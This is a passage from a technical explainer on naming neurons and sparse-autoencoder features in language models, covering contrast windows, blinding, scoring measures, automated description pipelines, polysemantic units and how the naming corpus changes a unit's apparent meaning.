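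Text embeddings tend to reflect subject matter more than grammar, so the near misses for a recipe will mostly be other recipes. These help if the neuron responds to verb forms, but not if it responds to cooking. Asking a language model to write near misses is less reliable. EleutherAI says models are not very good at consistently producing text that almost contains a concept.

Using the top windows of other neurons as the contrast is a good check on a different problem. Text that strongly activates any neuron is often unusual, for example very short, repetitive or oddly formatted. With random sentences as the contrast, shortness seems to belong in the name of every BERT unit that Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda presented. Much of that difference in length would probably disappear if the contrast were the other units' top sentences. One window from each of 50 neurons in the same layer makes a suitable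 contrast, provided the neuron being named activates weakly on all of them.

A stricter version uses only the units most similar to the one under study. EleutherAI looked for sparse-autoencoder features with similar decoder directions, because large autoencoders often split one concept among several features. A good name should distinguish between those features. EleutherAI warned that its method didn't fully account for features that are active on the same text. For neurons, correlated activations are probably a better guide to similarity than output vectors, since two neurons can have the same effect on the residual stream but respond to different text.

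### Experiments with harder contrasts

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) directly compare random and hard contrasts on text. For each of eight language models, they sampled 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from activating examples alone. Another then read the description and judged whether each of a set of excerpts activated the feature. Up to 50 of the excerpts activated it. The rest were either 50 random inactive excerpts (the random contrast) or up to 50 inactive excerpts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction was active (the hard contrast). The score is AUROC, which here is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen activating excerpt above a randomly chosen inactive one.

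| Model | Random inactive excerpts | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The hard negatives lowered the score by 0.08 to 0.16, or by 0.04 to 0.10 when the two language models swapped roles. The descriptions for Gemma-2-9B look clearly better than those for GPT-2 when tested against random excerpts, but they are no better against hard negatives. The descriptions seem to get the general subject right but miss what is specific to the feature. However, two features with similar directions may represent nearly the same thing, and one sentence might not be enough to tell them apart.

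This result shows that names written without a contrast are often too broad, but not that adding a contrast would fix them. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) tested that fix in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, but on units of image models, so their numbers apply to text only by analogy. They took the 200 most active features of a sparse autoencoder and gave an image-reading language model a grid of the nine images that most activated each feature. In the contrast condition, they added a second grid containing, for each top image, the most similar image that activated the feature less than the feature's mean. Here they asked the model for three concepts present in all the images in the first grid and absent from the second.

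With top images alone, the model produced 390 different labels out of 600, and with contrast images added it produced 529. Adding contrast images also significantly improved the correlation between the activations predicted from each label and the feature's actual activations on real images, for all but one of the models that wrote the labels. The largest improvement was just over 18%. For one feature, the top images showed women in varied settings and the contrast images mostly showed men. The labels written from top images alone described general human activity, while those written with contrast images were about women.

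The gains were smaller when the new labels were added to a large existing vocabulary. Several selection methods chose a label for each unit from the combined set, and an image generator then produced pictures of what the label described. Adding labels written from top images alone raised the units' average activation on these pictures by 8.0%, while adding labels written with a contrast raised it by 10.3%. Correlation with activations on real images differed between the two by at most 0.4 percentage points for any method. The existing vocabulary probably already contained an adequate label for many of the units.

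Bouanani and colleagues also used the contrast to choose among existing labels. Their method represents each top image by an embedding φ(*x*⁺) and removes from it the part that points in the same direction as the embedding of its near miss, φ(*x*⁻):

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The angle brackets denote the similarity between the two embeddings, and γ sets how much of their shared content to subtract, from none at 0 to all at 1. The best label is the one whose embedding is closest to the activation-weighted sum of the results. For a feature whose top images nearly all show spiders on webs, other methods gave the label "spider", but this one gave "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly. The same subtraction turned a correct "elephant" into "elephant tree", because the near misses were other animals from the same habitat and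 the method removed everything to do with animals. With γ at 0.5, the label was "African elephant". On a set of skin photographs, top images and near misses had an average similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction without added labels gave a correlation of 12.2% there, compared with 18.3% for the method it extends, which uses no contrast.

Contrast windows that are too similar to the top-activating windows can harm names written from text in a similar way. A reader who sees recipes in both sets may base the name on a trivial difference between them, even if the neuron is just more active on recipes than on other text.

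Contrast windows fit easily into existing prompts. Liu and colleagues use almost the same naming prompt as *ADAG* (2026), which describes groups of units in a language model. Both prompts include the explanation that the neuron doesn't activate on an excerpt with no highlighted tokens, but their only question is what makes the neuron activate. Bouanani and colleagues instead ask what is present in one set and absent from the other. The Delphi library has an option to put both kinds of example into one prompt.

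### Thresholds, numbers and blinding

The researcher should decide what counts as low activation before she reads any windows. Suppose the neuron's activation peaks at 1.2 in a window from a knitting pattern. That window supports the name "instructions" if 1.2 counts as active, and is evidence against it if 1.2 counts as low. If she sets the threshold after reading the window, she can choose a value that favors the name she already prefers.

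Gated neurons are seldom exactly zero, so the threshold for contrast windows needs some care. Bouanani and colleagues used activation below the mean for images, but that rule would work poorly here. A few high peaks can pull the mean above most of the other values, so windows that moderately activate the neuron could be counted as low. A window that peaks at −5 is also below the mean, even though the neuron responds to it strongly. It is safer to rank random windows by their largest absolute activation at any token and draw the contrast windows from the lower half. Windows between that limit and the minimum for active windows belong to neither set.

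The number of windows to draw depends on whether a person or a program reads them. Fifty are enough for a person to notice common properties, but a property absent from all 50 could still occur in up to about 6% of the corpus (at 95% confidence). The limit is roughly 3/*n* for *n* windows. A program that counts words can use thousands of random windows with little extra computation. Hard negatives take more effort to find, and one per top window is a reasonable number. When Bouanani and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 10 to 100, their method did best with 30 to 40. For one network, the average activation on generated images was 32.2% of the maximum with 10 pairs, 34.4% with 30 and 32.9% with 100. Since the standard error is about 1.9 points, the number of pairs seems to matter little in this range.

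Readers are also quick to see patterns. Human annotators have reported a pattern in 14% of sets that contained only random sentences. Someone who knows which windows are the top ones may look harder for the expected property in them and be more generous with borderline cases, such as whether "oven preheated to 200 degrees" counts as an instruction. To prevent this, the researcher can mix the two sets, hide the activations, and have someone record whether each window has the property before revealing which set it came from.

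Formatting can also reveal which set is which. If the peak token is highlighted only in the top windows, the reader can tell the sets apart by the highlighting. It is better to mark one token in every window, at the same position. Each of Delisle and Tan's excerpts has a target token and up to 32 tokens before it, whether or not the feature is active. A language model that tags windows should receive them one at a time, without the activations. The researcher can also sometimes give the reader two random sets and check how often the reader still reports a difference.

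### Measuring the difference

In an invented example, 40 of a neuron's 50 top-activating windows are recipes and 38 contain imperative verbs. Of 50 random windows, one is a recipe and two contain imperatives.

The simplest measure is the difference in rates. For recipes it is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, and for imperatives 0.76 − 0.04 = 0.72. This works well for properties that are common in at least one set. For words, which are mostly rare, the log-odds ratio is more useful because it shows how many times more likely a word is in one set than in the other. If *a* of *n* top windows and *b* of *m* contrast windows contain the word, then

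$$L = \ln\frac{a+\tfrac12}{n-a+\tfrac12} - \ln\frac{b+\tfrac12}{m-b+\tfrac12}$$

Adding ½ to each count smooths the score, which would otherwise be infinite for a word that never occurs in the contrast windows. Counting each word once per window prevents one repetitive window from dominating the list. The standard error is approximately the square root of the sum of 1/(count + ½) over the four counts.

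Suppose "whisk" occurs in 6 of the 50 top windows and in none of the 50 random ones. Then *L* is 2.7 with a standard error of 1.5, which is weak evidence of an association. If it occurs in 5 of 5,000 random windows instead, *L* is 4.9 with a standard error of 0.6, which is very strong evidence. Comparing thousands of words will still produce some large scores by chance, so the researcher should check the highest-scoring words on a second batch of windows.

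AUROC suits properties that come in degrees, such as the share of verbs in a window. Here it is the chance that a random top window scores higher on the property than a random contrast window, with ties counted as half. For a property that is either present or absent, AUROC equals ½ plus half the difference between its rate in top windows and its rate in contrast windows (top minus contrast).

| Property | Top windows | Random windows | Difference in rates | Log-odds ratio | AUROC |
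|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipe | 40 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.78 | 4.85 | 0.89 |
| imperative verb | 38 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.72 | 4.09 | 0.86 |

"Recipe" scores slightly higher on all three measures, but the standard errors of the log-odds ratios, about 0.9 and 0.7, are too large for the order to be meaningful. Two more recipes in the random set would have reversed the order for the log-odds ratio. Both names fit, and a larger random contrast wouldn't do much to distinguish them, because at least 28 of the top windows have both properties. All three measures also depend on the choice of contrast. If the researcher matched the sets on genre, 40 of the 50 contrast windows would also be recipes, and the AUROC for "recipe" would be 0.5 whatever the neuron responds to.

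### Separating two names that both fit

She therefore needs text in which the two properties come apart. Continuing the invented example, she collects recipe passages with and without imperatives (an introduction about the cook's grandmother, say) and does the same for software manuals. The neuron's mean activations are:

| | Imperative | No imperative |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Software manual | 3.6 | 0.1 |

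The effect of the imperative is the average difference it makes within each genre, and the effect of the recipe is the average difference it makes with and without imperatives:

$$\text{imperative} = \frac{(4.1-0.3)+(3.6-0.1)}{2} = 3.65$$

$$\text{recipe} = \frac{(4.1-3.6)+(0.3-0.1)}{2} = 0.35$$

The neuron responds to imperatives, and the recipes ranked highest mainly because they contain so many. If activations within each group have a standard deviation of 2 and each group has 25 windows, both effects have a standard error of 0.4, so the recipe effect could easily be zero.

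She should look at the four means as well as the averages. If software manuals with imperatives had averaged only 0.2, the neuron would have responded only to the two properties together, and the right name would have been "imperatives in recipes". But the two effects would have been 1.95 and 2.05, so from those alone she might have concluded that each property contributes about equally.

She has to choose the windows for this comparison by their properties, without looking at their activations. If she filled the first group with top-activating windows and the others with low-activation ones, the group means would only reflect her selection. *CE-Bench* (2025) follows a similar principle with constructed text. It runs pairs of stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways through a model and its sparse autoencoder, then compares each feature's mean activation on the two stories.

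The design separates only the properties that the researcher thought to vary. Imperatives in recipes and manuals often begin a sentence, so the neuron might respond to any verb in that position, which a window such as "Baking takes forty minutes" would help test. Both genres also give practical instructions, so the neuron might not respond to the many other imperatives in web text, such as "Sign up for our newsletter". The tally from the recording pass provides a quick check. If about 4% of all windows contain an imperative and imperatives generally activate the neuron, its base rate should be at least a few per cent. If the rate is only 0.1%, the neuron does not respond to most imperatives and the name is still too broad.

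## Writing a name from the two sets of windows

The researcher now describes how the top-activating windows differ from the contrast windows. She can do this herself in a few minutes per neuron, or have a language model do it for the whole network. The steps are much the same, and they are easier to follow when done by hand.

### Naming by hand

She starts by marking the peak token in each top window and covering everything after it, because later text can't have influenced the activation. This is easy to forget when writing the name. The invented neuron should be named "until" after an imperative verb. Its earlier name ("until" in an instruction, before the state that ends the step) relied on text like "golden" or "the sauce thickens", which the model hasn't yet read when it reaches "until".

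Next she lists candidate names at different levels. For this neuron, they might be the word "until" (token), "until" after an imperative verb (syntax), cooking (topic) and recipes (genre). She then crosses out every name that wrongly predicts activation in a contrast window. With the contrast windows from the earlier example, only "until" after an imperative verb remains.

If several names are left, she keeps the narrowest one that the contrast supports. At least one low-activation window must justify each qualification in the name. To add "in a recipe", for example, she would need a window from another genre in which "until" follows an imperative and the neuron's activation stays low. She also drops any qualification that excludes windows that activate the neuron. Here, "in a recipe" would exclude the knitting pattern, which activates it.

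A published example comes from Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a project of the research lab Transluce. For neuron 8883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they show four top-activating windows:

- a notice in capitals that shareholders "will be able to obtain a free copy" of some documents
- a Russian answer about data sets
- a software bug report with the status "CLOSED NOTABUG"
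- an Italian sentence about black holes, with the word "stabilito" (established)

A language model proposed five names. Each name's score is the correlation between the neuron's activations on held-out text and the activations a second model predicts from that name.

| Level | Proposed name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| genre | technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| unclear | technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
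| topic | stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| token | capitalised letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| token | the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |

The genre name fits the notice and the bug report but not the other two windows. The topic name probably comes from reading "stab" as part of "stable". A name based on capital letters also fits only two windows. But all four windows contain an *a* followed by a *b*, in "ABLE", "NOTABUG", "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов", which begins with the Cyrillic letters for "nab".

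Even the winning name is more of a list than a rule. "The letters *ab* in a word" would be shorter, but it doesn't fit "aty" and "EB". Before shortening the name, the researcher should check words that the examples don't cover, such as "fabric" and "habit", as well as "steady", which means "stable" but doesn't contain *ab*.

### Too broad or too narrow

Top-activating windows often fit both a broad name and a narrow one. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their names and top-activating text, has three names for one sparse-autoencoder feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each from a different language model. One is "scientific texts". Another mentions the protein complex PRC2 and the chemical reaction it catalyses. The third, which refers to jargon and acronyms from epigenetics and biochemistry, is in between. A researcher would choose among them by checking the feature's activation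 on an epigenetics paper that doesn't mention PRC2, then on a physics paper. For another feature, Neuronpedia gives the names "-scale" and "large-scale", and a researcher could tell which is right by checking a few windows containing "small-scale".

A name can be too broad at one end of a neuron's activation range and too narrow at the other. Choi and colleagues present a neuron under the heading "West/East coast". The four windows with the most negative activations are all about the Pacific Northwest, with places such as Portland and Puget Sound, so "West coast" may be too broad. One of the most positive windows is about skiing in California's eastern Sierra, so "east" may fit better than "East coast". Windows about Los Angeles and Eastern Europe would test these two corrections.

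### A formula for specificity

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) expresses the idea of a name specific to these windows as a formula. The paper introduces MILAN, a method for naming units of image networks, so its "windows" are image regions. For a unit with top-activating regions *E*, MILAN looks for the description *d* with the highest pointwise mutual information:

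$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person who sees the regions is to write *d*, and the second measures how likely a person is to write *d* regardless of the unit. By Bayes' rule, the difference equals log *p*(*E* | *d*) − log *p*(*E*). Since *p*(*E*) is the same for every name, the difference is largest for the name that makes these regions most probable.

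MILAN estimates both probabilities from about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for the top regions of 20,000 units. So *p*(*d*) compares a unit with the top regions of other units, not with regions where the unit itself is inactive. It works like a contrast set made from other neurons' top windows.

One unit in the paper responds to grass near animals. Suppose that 10% of people would write "animals" for its regions and 5% would write it for any unit, while the figures for "grass near animals" are 2% and 0.05%. "Animals" is the more likely description, but its pmi is ln 2 ≈ 0.7, while the pmi of "grass near animals" is ln 40 ≈ 3.7.

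MILAN multiplies the second term by 0.2, because at full strength it penalises common words such as "the" and produces garbled descriptions. With that weight, "animals" would score −1.7 and beat the specific name, at −2.4. The specific name would win only with a weight above 0.35. MILAN also ranks only 50 descriptions, all of which its captioning model assigns high probability. With these two changes, the rule does little more than break near-ties in favour of the specific name.

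The gains are correspondingly small. On four networks that MILAN hadn't seen in training, the second term raised the similarity between its names and human descriptions by 0.01 to 0.08, from a baseline of 0.27 to 0.34. MILAN still produced vague names such as "similar color patterns", and its name for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

### Having a language model write the name

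In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 named every neuron in GPT-2. To show which tokens activated the neuron, the prompt listed every token beside a number from 0 to 10. Choi and colleagues leave the text intact and put double curly braces around the most active tokens, setting the threshold so that each prompt has at least three marked tokens. Names written from this format scored higher, possibly because OpenAI's numbers break up the text. EleutherAI similarly marks tokens with double angle brackets.

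The name can end up describing the marks. Liu and colleagues also use double curly braces, and one of their final names for neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B is about code with oddly placed or empty double braces. Some code does contain these, but the name probably describes the marks in the prompt. Marking with a pair of symbols that never occurs in the corpus would prevent this.

Choi and colleagues give the model 10 to 20 top-activating windows and one worked example. In typical instructions, Liu and colleagues ask the model what features of the text strongly activate the neuron, explain the marks, and warn that the description can't depend on words after the active one.

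Giving the model more guidance doesn't necessarily help. EleutherAI had the model reason in steps when naming sparse-autoencoder features. The model listed up to five interesting tokens, then what the texts had in common, then the next tokens that the feature makes more likely, and then wrote the name. When Choi and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning on neurons, scores fell, as they did when the prompt contained more than one worked example. Choi and colleagues suspect that both additions make the drafts too similar.

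A single draft is unreliable, as the scores for neuron 8883 show, so Choi and colleagues vary the number of windows and the worked example from draft to draft, score all the drafts and keep the best. If one draft in five is good, the chance of getting at least one good draft is 67% with five drafts and over 99% with 25. As the number of drafts grows, the average score of the best one rises quickly at first and then levels off. A power law fitted to the first 25 drafts correctly predicted the scores for up to 50.

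This pipeline uses contrast windows to rank the names but not to write them. Choi and colleagues score each draft on 20 held-out top-activating windows and five random ones. A name like "technical terms" scores worse on the random windows if it predicts activation in most text. A name that is only slightly too broad is barely penalised, because five random windows are unlikely to include closely related text on which the neuron stays inactive. Pilot users of the lab's own interface ran into this limitation because, to steer the model by its neurons, they also needed to know in which related contexts a neuron stays inactive.

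### Naming all the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Choi and colleagues named all 458,752 neurons of this model, with separate names for positive and negative activations. Their corpus combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, cut to at most 95 tokens and presented to the model as chat messages. They divided it into three equal parts, one for writing names, one for choosing among them and one for a final test.

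They first had GPT-4o-mini write 50 drafts for each sign of 2,000 neurons. They then trained it on the winning drafts, a step called distillation, so that it would write good names more often. They estimated that the original model would have needed 150 drafts to match the trained model's results with 50. The trained model wrote 25 drafts for each sign of every neuron, about 23 million in total, and they put the winners in a public database. The drafts cost $15,951 and the scoring $5,174, or about $0.046 per neuron and $0.023 per name.

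Choi and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself to write names, using the database entries for 8,000 neurons. With only 8 billion parameters, it scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini. The names in the database still come from GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers could run more efficiently.

One of the researchers also named 100 randomly chosen neurons by hand from the same top-activating windows, taking about 3.6 minutes per neuron. On the final test, the automatic names had a mean score of 0.61, against 0.55 for the human ones, and did better on 75 of the 100 neurons. However, the automatic method had 25 attempts per neuron, while the researcher averaged three. The scoring model had also learned from names written by a similar automatic describer. With a scoring model that had not learned from such names, the means were 0.38 for the automatic names and 0.34 for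 the human ones, and the automatic names did better on 65 neurons. By this measure, the automatic names are at least as good as those a practised person writes in a few minutes.

### Neurons with several meanings

A name that perfectly describes one meaning of a polysemantic neuron still gets a low score. If 20 windows each contain one strongly active token, and the name predicts four of those tokens and no others, its correlation with the real activations is only about √(4/20), or 0.45. A name for one meaning should therefore be tested on windows that show that meaning and on inactive windows.

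The simplest solution is to allow several names. In *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024) used language models to extract about two dozen topics from Amazon reviews, such as colour and sound, and to decide which topics each review mentions. They then gave each BERT unit every topic that was frequent enough in the 1% of reviews that activated it most. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are the 768 outputs of a fully connected layer, read at a special token at the start of the review, rather than MLP neurons. The method uses no contrast reviews, so a topic that is common in all reviews can become a name for many units. A list such as "colour, sound" also doesn't show whether the unit responds to either topic alone or only to both together.

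Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope splits a broad draft into conditions, clusters them, and tries to improve the wording of one condition from each cluster. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o is given the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones, and the best is kept. Average scores rose by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested. The baseline was NeuronScope without the rewording, so this result shows that rewording helps but doesn't test whether splitting does. The rewording prompt also contains no windows, so GPT-4o can only find which details to change by trial and error.

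Neuron 8893, the one with the double braces, shows how the stages can go wrong. The first drafts described three patterns: words such as "calculate", the start of a comment or line of code, and incomplete or faulty code. NeuronScope split these into 16 conditions and ended with six names. None of them covered calculation, perhaps because the clustering algorithm discards points outside dense groups. The six names also overlap, since two describe the start of a comment and two others describe unfinished or faulty code.

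Sometimes a neuron's several names are narrower and broader versions of one another. For neuron 12085 in layer 5, the single-name baseline lists cities such as Corvallis, Rolla, Pullman and Stillwater, often mentioned with a university. NeuronScope gives three names: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The listed places are all American college towns, and "American college towns" would be a better name than any of the three. Before concluding that a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher should check whether one name covers the others.

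She can also cluster the windows before writing names. She computes a text embedding for the part of each window up to the peak, groups similar windows, and names each group using the other groups as an additional contrast. But embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so they would separate the "until" neuron's recipes from its knitting patterns, although the neuron responds to the same thing in both. She should therefore merge groups that receive the same name.

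*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by grouping activations according to their causes inside the model. It works on a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. For each activating token, it multiplies every input by its weight to find how much that input contributed, then clusters the tokens by these contributions. Each cluster gets its own subunit. DUNE assigns an input that matters much more to one cluster to that cluster's subunit, and divides the weight of a shared input equally.

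Suppose a unit computes 2*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃. On web styling, the inputs are (3, 0, 1), and on conversation they are (0, 5, 1), so the unit's values are 7 and 6. The inputs contribute (6, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 1), so the similar values have different causes. DUNE would split the unit into 2*q*₁ + ½*q*₃ and *q*₂ + ½*q*₃. The first subunit gives 6.5 on web styling and 0.5 on conversation, and the second gives 0.5 and 5.5. Their sum is always the original value, so the split doesn't change the model's behaviour.

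DUNE is mainly a method for image models, but Bağcı and colleagues also applied it to two small language models. There, they use "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, so the hidden neurons are its inputs. Unit 139 in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M responds both to web styling code and to conversational prose such as "There were no secrets on Main Street." Its single name, "text describing software development and troubleshooting", doesn't cover the conversational prose. DUNE split the unit into 24 subunits. The eight with published names include font styles, HTML and CSS code, the Middle East, dates in system logs, and discussions of whiteness as a social concept, but none is about conversation.

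Across the layer, names predicted activity better for DUNE's subunits than for the original units, with scores of 75.9 and 62.1. The best learned features reached 80.7. In another test, a language model had to find the one passage out of five that didn't activate the unit. For the subunits, it succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It succeeded 38.3% of the time when the activating passages had to reach at least 75% of the subunit's maximum. The subunits therefore still respond weakly to a mixture of things, though their strong activations are fairly coherent.

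### When no name fits

The best of 25 drafts can still be a bad name. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distribution of Choi and colleagues' scores has two peaks, which suggests that their method works for one group of neurons and mostly fails for another. The database still has a name for each sign of every neuron.

The researcher needs a rule for rejecting even the best draft. She could take names written for other neurons and score them on the same held-out windows. Since the winning draft is the best of 25, she should compare it with the best of 25 such names. If the draft isn't clearly better, she should record "no name found".

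Another check is to write the name twice, from separate halves of the corpus. Mondal and colleagues did this and found that the two sets of topics overlapped by 95%. The name also has to distinguish the top-activating windows from the contrast windows, because a vague name such as "technical terms" could easily come up both times.

A neuron marked "no name found" may still do something, since its trigger may be missing from the windows or the corpus. The entry should state which corpus, activation range and contrast windows the researcher used, so that someone else can try different ones.

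## How the genre of the corpus changes the name

A different corpus can produce a completely different name for the same neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ranked sentences from four corpora separately by how strongly they activated the same units of BERT. Most of the lists had clear patterns, but the patterns for a given unit usually changed with the corpus.

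### One unit, three names

The four corpora contained 624,712 sentences in all:

| Corpus | Text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | a random part of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Toronto BookCorpus | sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

BERT reads a special token at the start of every sentence. Its final layer outputs 768 numbers for that token, which researchers often use as an embedding of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron, though they are not MLP neurons.

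For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top QNLI sentences begin with a date, such as the day in 1940 when an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In the top sentences from the novels, somebody takes out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have named the neuron "questions about songs", "dated events" or "taking an object out of a bag or pocket", depending on the corpus, and the name would have fit the top sentences.

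To measure how common this is, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or chosen at random. Some sets contained the sentences that scored highest on a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences fitting the pattern |
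|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The random directions are the most important control. Nothing in BERT's training singles out a random direction, yet its top sentences look as meaningful as a neuron's. A coherent set of top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit has its own meaning. One reader also isn't enough, since at least one annotator found a pattern in 52% of the random sets (last row).

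Across the four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The paper says 25 neurons were annotated, but its counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, so 25 is probably the number of sets, and the average may be based on fewer neurons.

The annotators also had no low-activation sentences to compare with the top ones, and a broader name might have covered several of the patterns. All nine sentences the paper quotes for neuron 221 contain a proper name, and eight contain at least two. Nine sentences are weak evidence, especially since Wikipedia is full of names, but "several proper names in one sentence" would be worth testing against low-activation sentences from each corpus.

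### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore differ between corpora. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps and those in Egypt are on the Mediterranean coast, although "north" doesn't mean mountains or sea.

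The second cause is local coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours that share a subject. This would explain why random directions look meaningful too. To test this, the researchers compared the distribution of similarities among a unit's top sentences with the distribution of similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the corpus. The overlap between the two distributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures are so low that local coherence may be only part of the explanation.

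A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. The top-ten lists for all 768 neurons on the Quora corpus have 7,680 places, and the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of them. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in 56 lists. A sentence that appears in so many lists is little help in naming any one neuron. The changing patterns remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

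The third cause is annotator error. Among the six annotators, the number of patterns found per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
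- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one corpus's sentences lie.
- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

They looked for the first two by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency consistently rose or consistently fell from the lowest group to the highest. They did this for the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. If a token's five frequencies were in random order, the chance of such a trend would be 2/5!, or 1.7%.

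In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the neuron–token pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since four independent random orders would all be steady about once in 13 million cases. Global concepts therefore seem to exist in BERT.

With this many sentences, even a weak association could produce a steady trend. The tokens with the most trends are very general, such as "can", "is" and "was". If these tokens reflect global concepts, those concepts may have more to do with grammar than with subjects such as songs or wars.

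### Evidence from generative models

The BERT result may not apply to the MLP neurons of a generative model. An MLP neuron has its own input weights, and the activation function acts on it separately, so there is more reason to expect a specific response from it than from one coordinate of an embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues thought the same thing happened in two earlier layers of BERT, but they checked those layers only informally, without systematic annotation.

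The first cause seems to apply to generative models. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict a text's genre from the average activations of Mistral-7B. The best F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 on model-written text in five categories and 0.71 on real web text in eight. Classifiers did worse with activations from a copy of the model with random weights, so the words alone don't explain the result. Different genres produce measurably different activations, but this doesn't show how any single neuron behaves.

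Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that one kind of MLP neuron may not be subject to the illusion. They studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose output vectors closely match the embedding of one particular token. When active, such a neuron makes that token more likely as the next word, whatever the genre.

One of these neurons, in GPT-2 Large, promotes the word "number". Some attention heads activate it in text about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and others before phone or passport numbers. Someone naming the neuron from its top windows might call it "chart positions" if the corpus is music journalism, or "contact details" if it is web forms. The name "predicts *number*", which is based on the neuron's output, fits both cases.

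Neo and colleagues also checked where their top prompts came from. They ranked 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a corpus that combines many sources, and took the top 20 for each neuron. In the 50 cases they counted, the top prompts always came from at least two sources and typically from about four. This is encouraging, but it doesn't replace the BERT experiment, because the researchers chose neurons that were likely to be consistent and didn't rank the sources separately to see whether the patterns changed. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

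### Sparse-autoencoder features depend on their training text

As with a neuron, changing the text used to name a sparse-autoencoder feature changes only the windows the name is based on. The features themselves depend on the text used to train the autoencoder.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measures the second effect on GPT-2 Small. A feature counts as matched if another autoencoder has a feature with nearly the same decoder direction. Autoencoders trained on the Pile and on RedPajama, both broad mixtures, matched on 29% of features. For RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the figure was 6%.

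These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because autoencoders differ even when they are trained on identical text. In the same study, changing only the random seed left 55% of features matched in the largest dictionaries and more in smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in a much larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. The match also depends on the amount of training text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens of training text to 29% with 50 million. A low match between autoencoders trained on different corpora is evidence of a corpus effect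 only if it is clearly below the match between two seeds, with the amount of text held constant.

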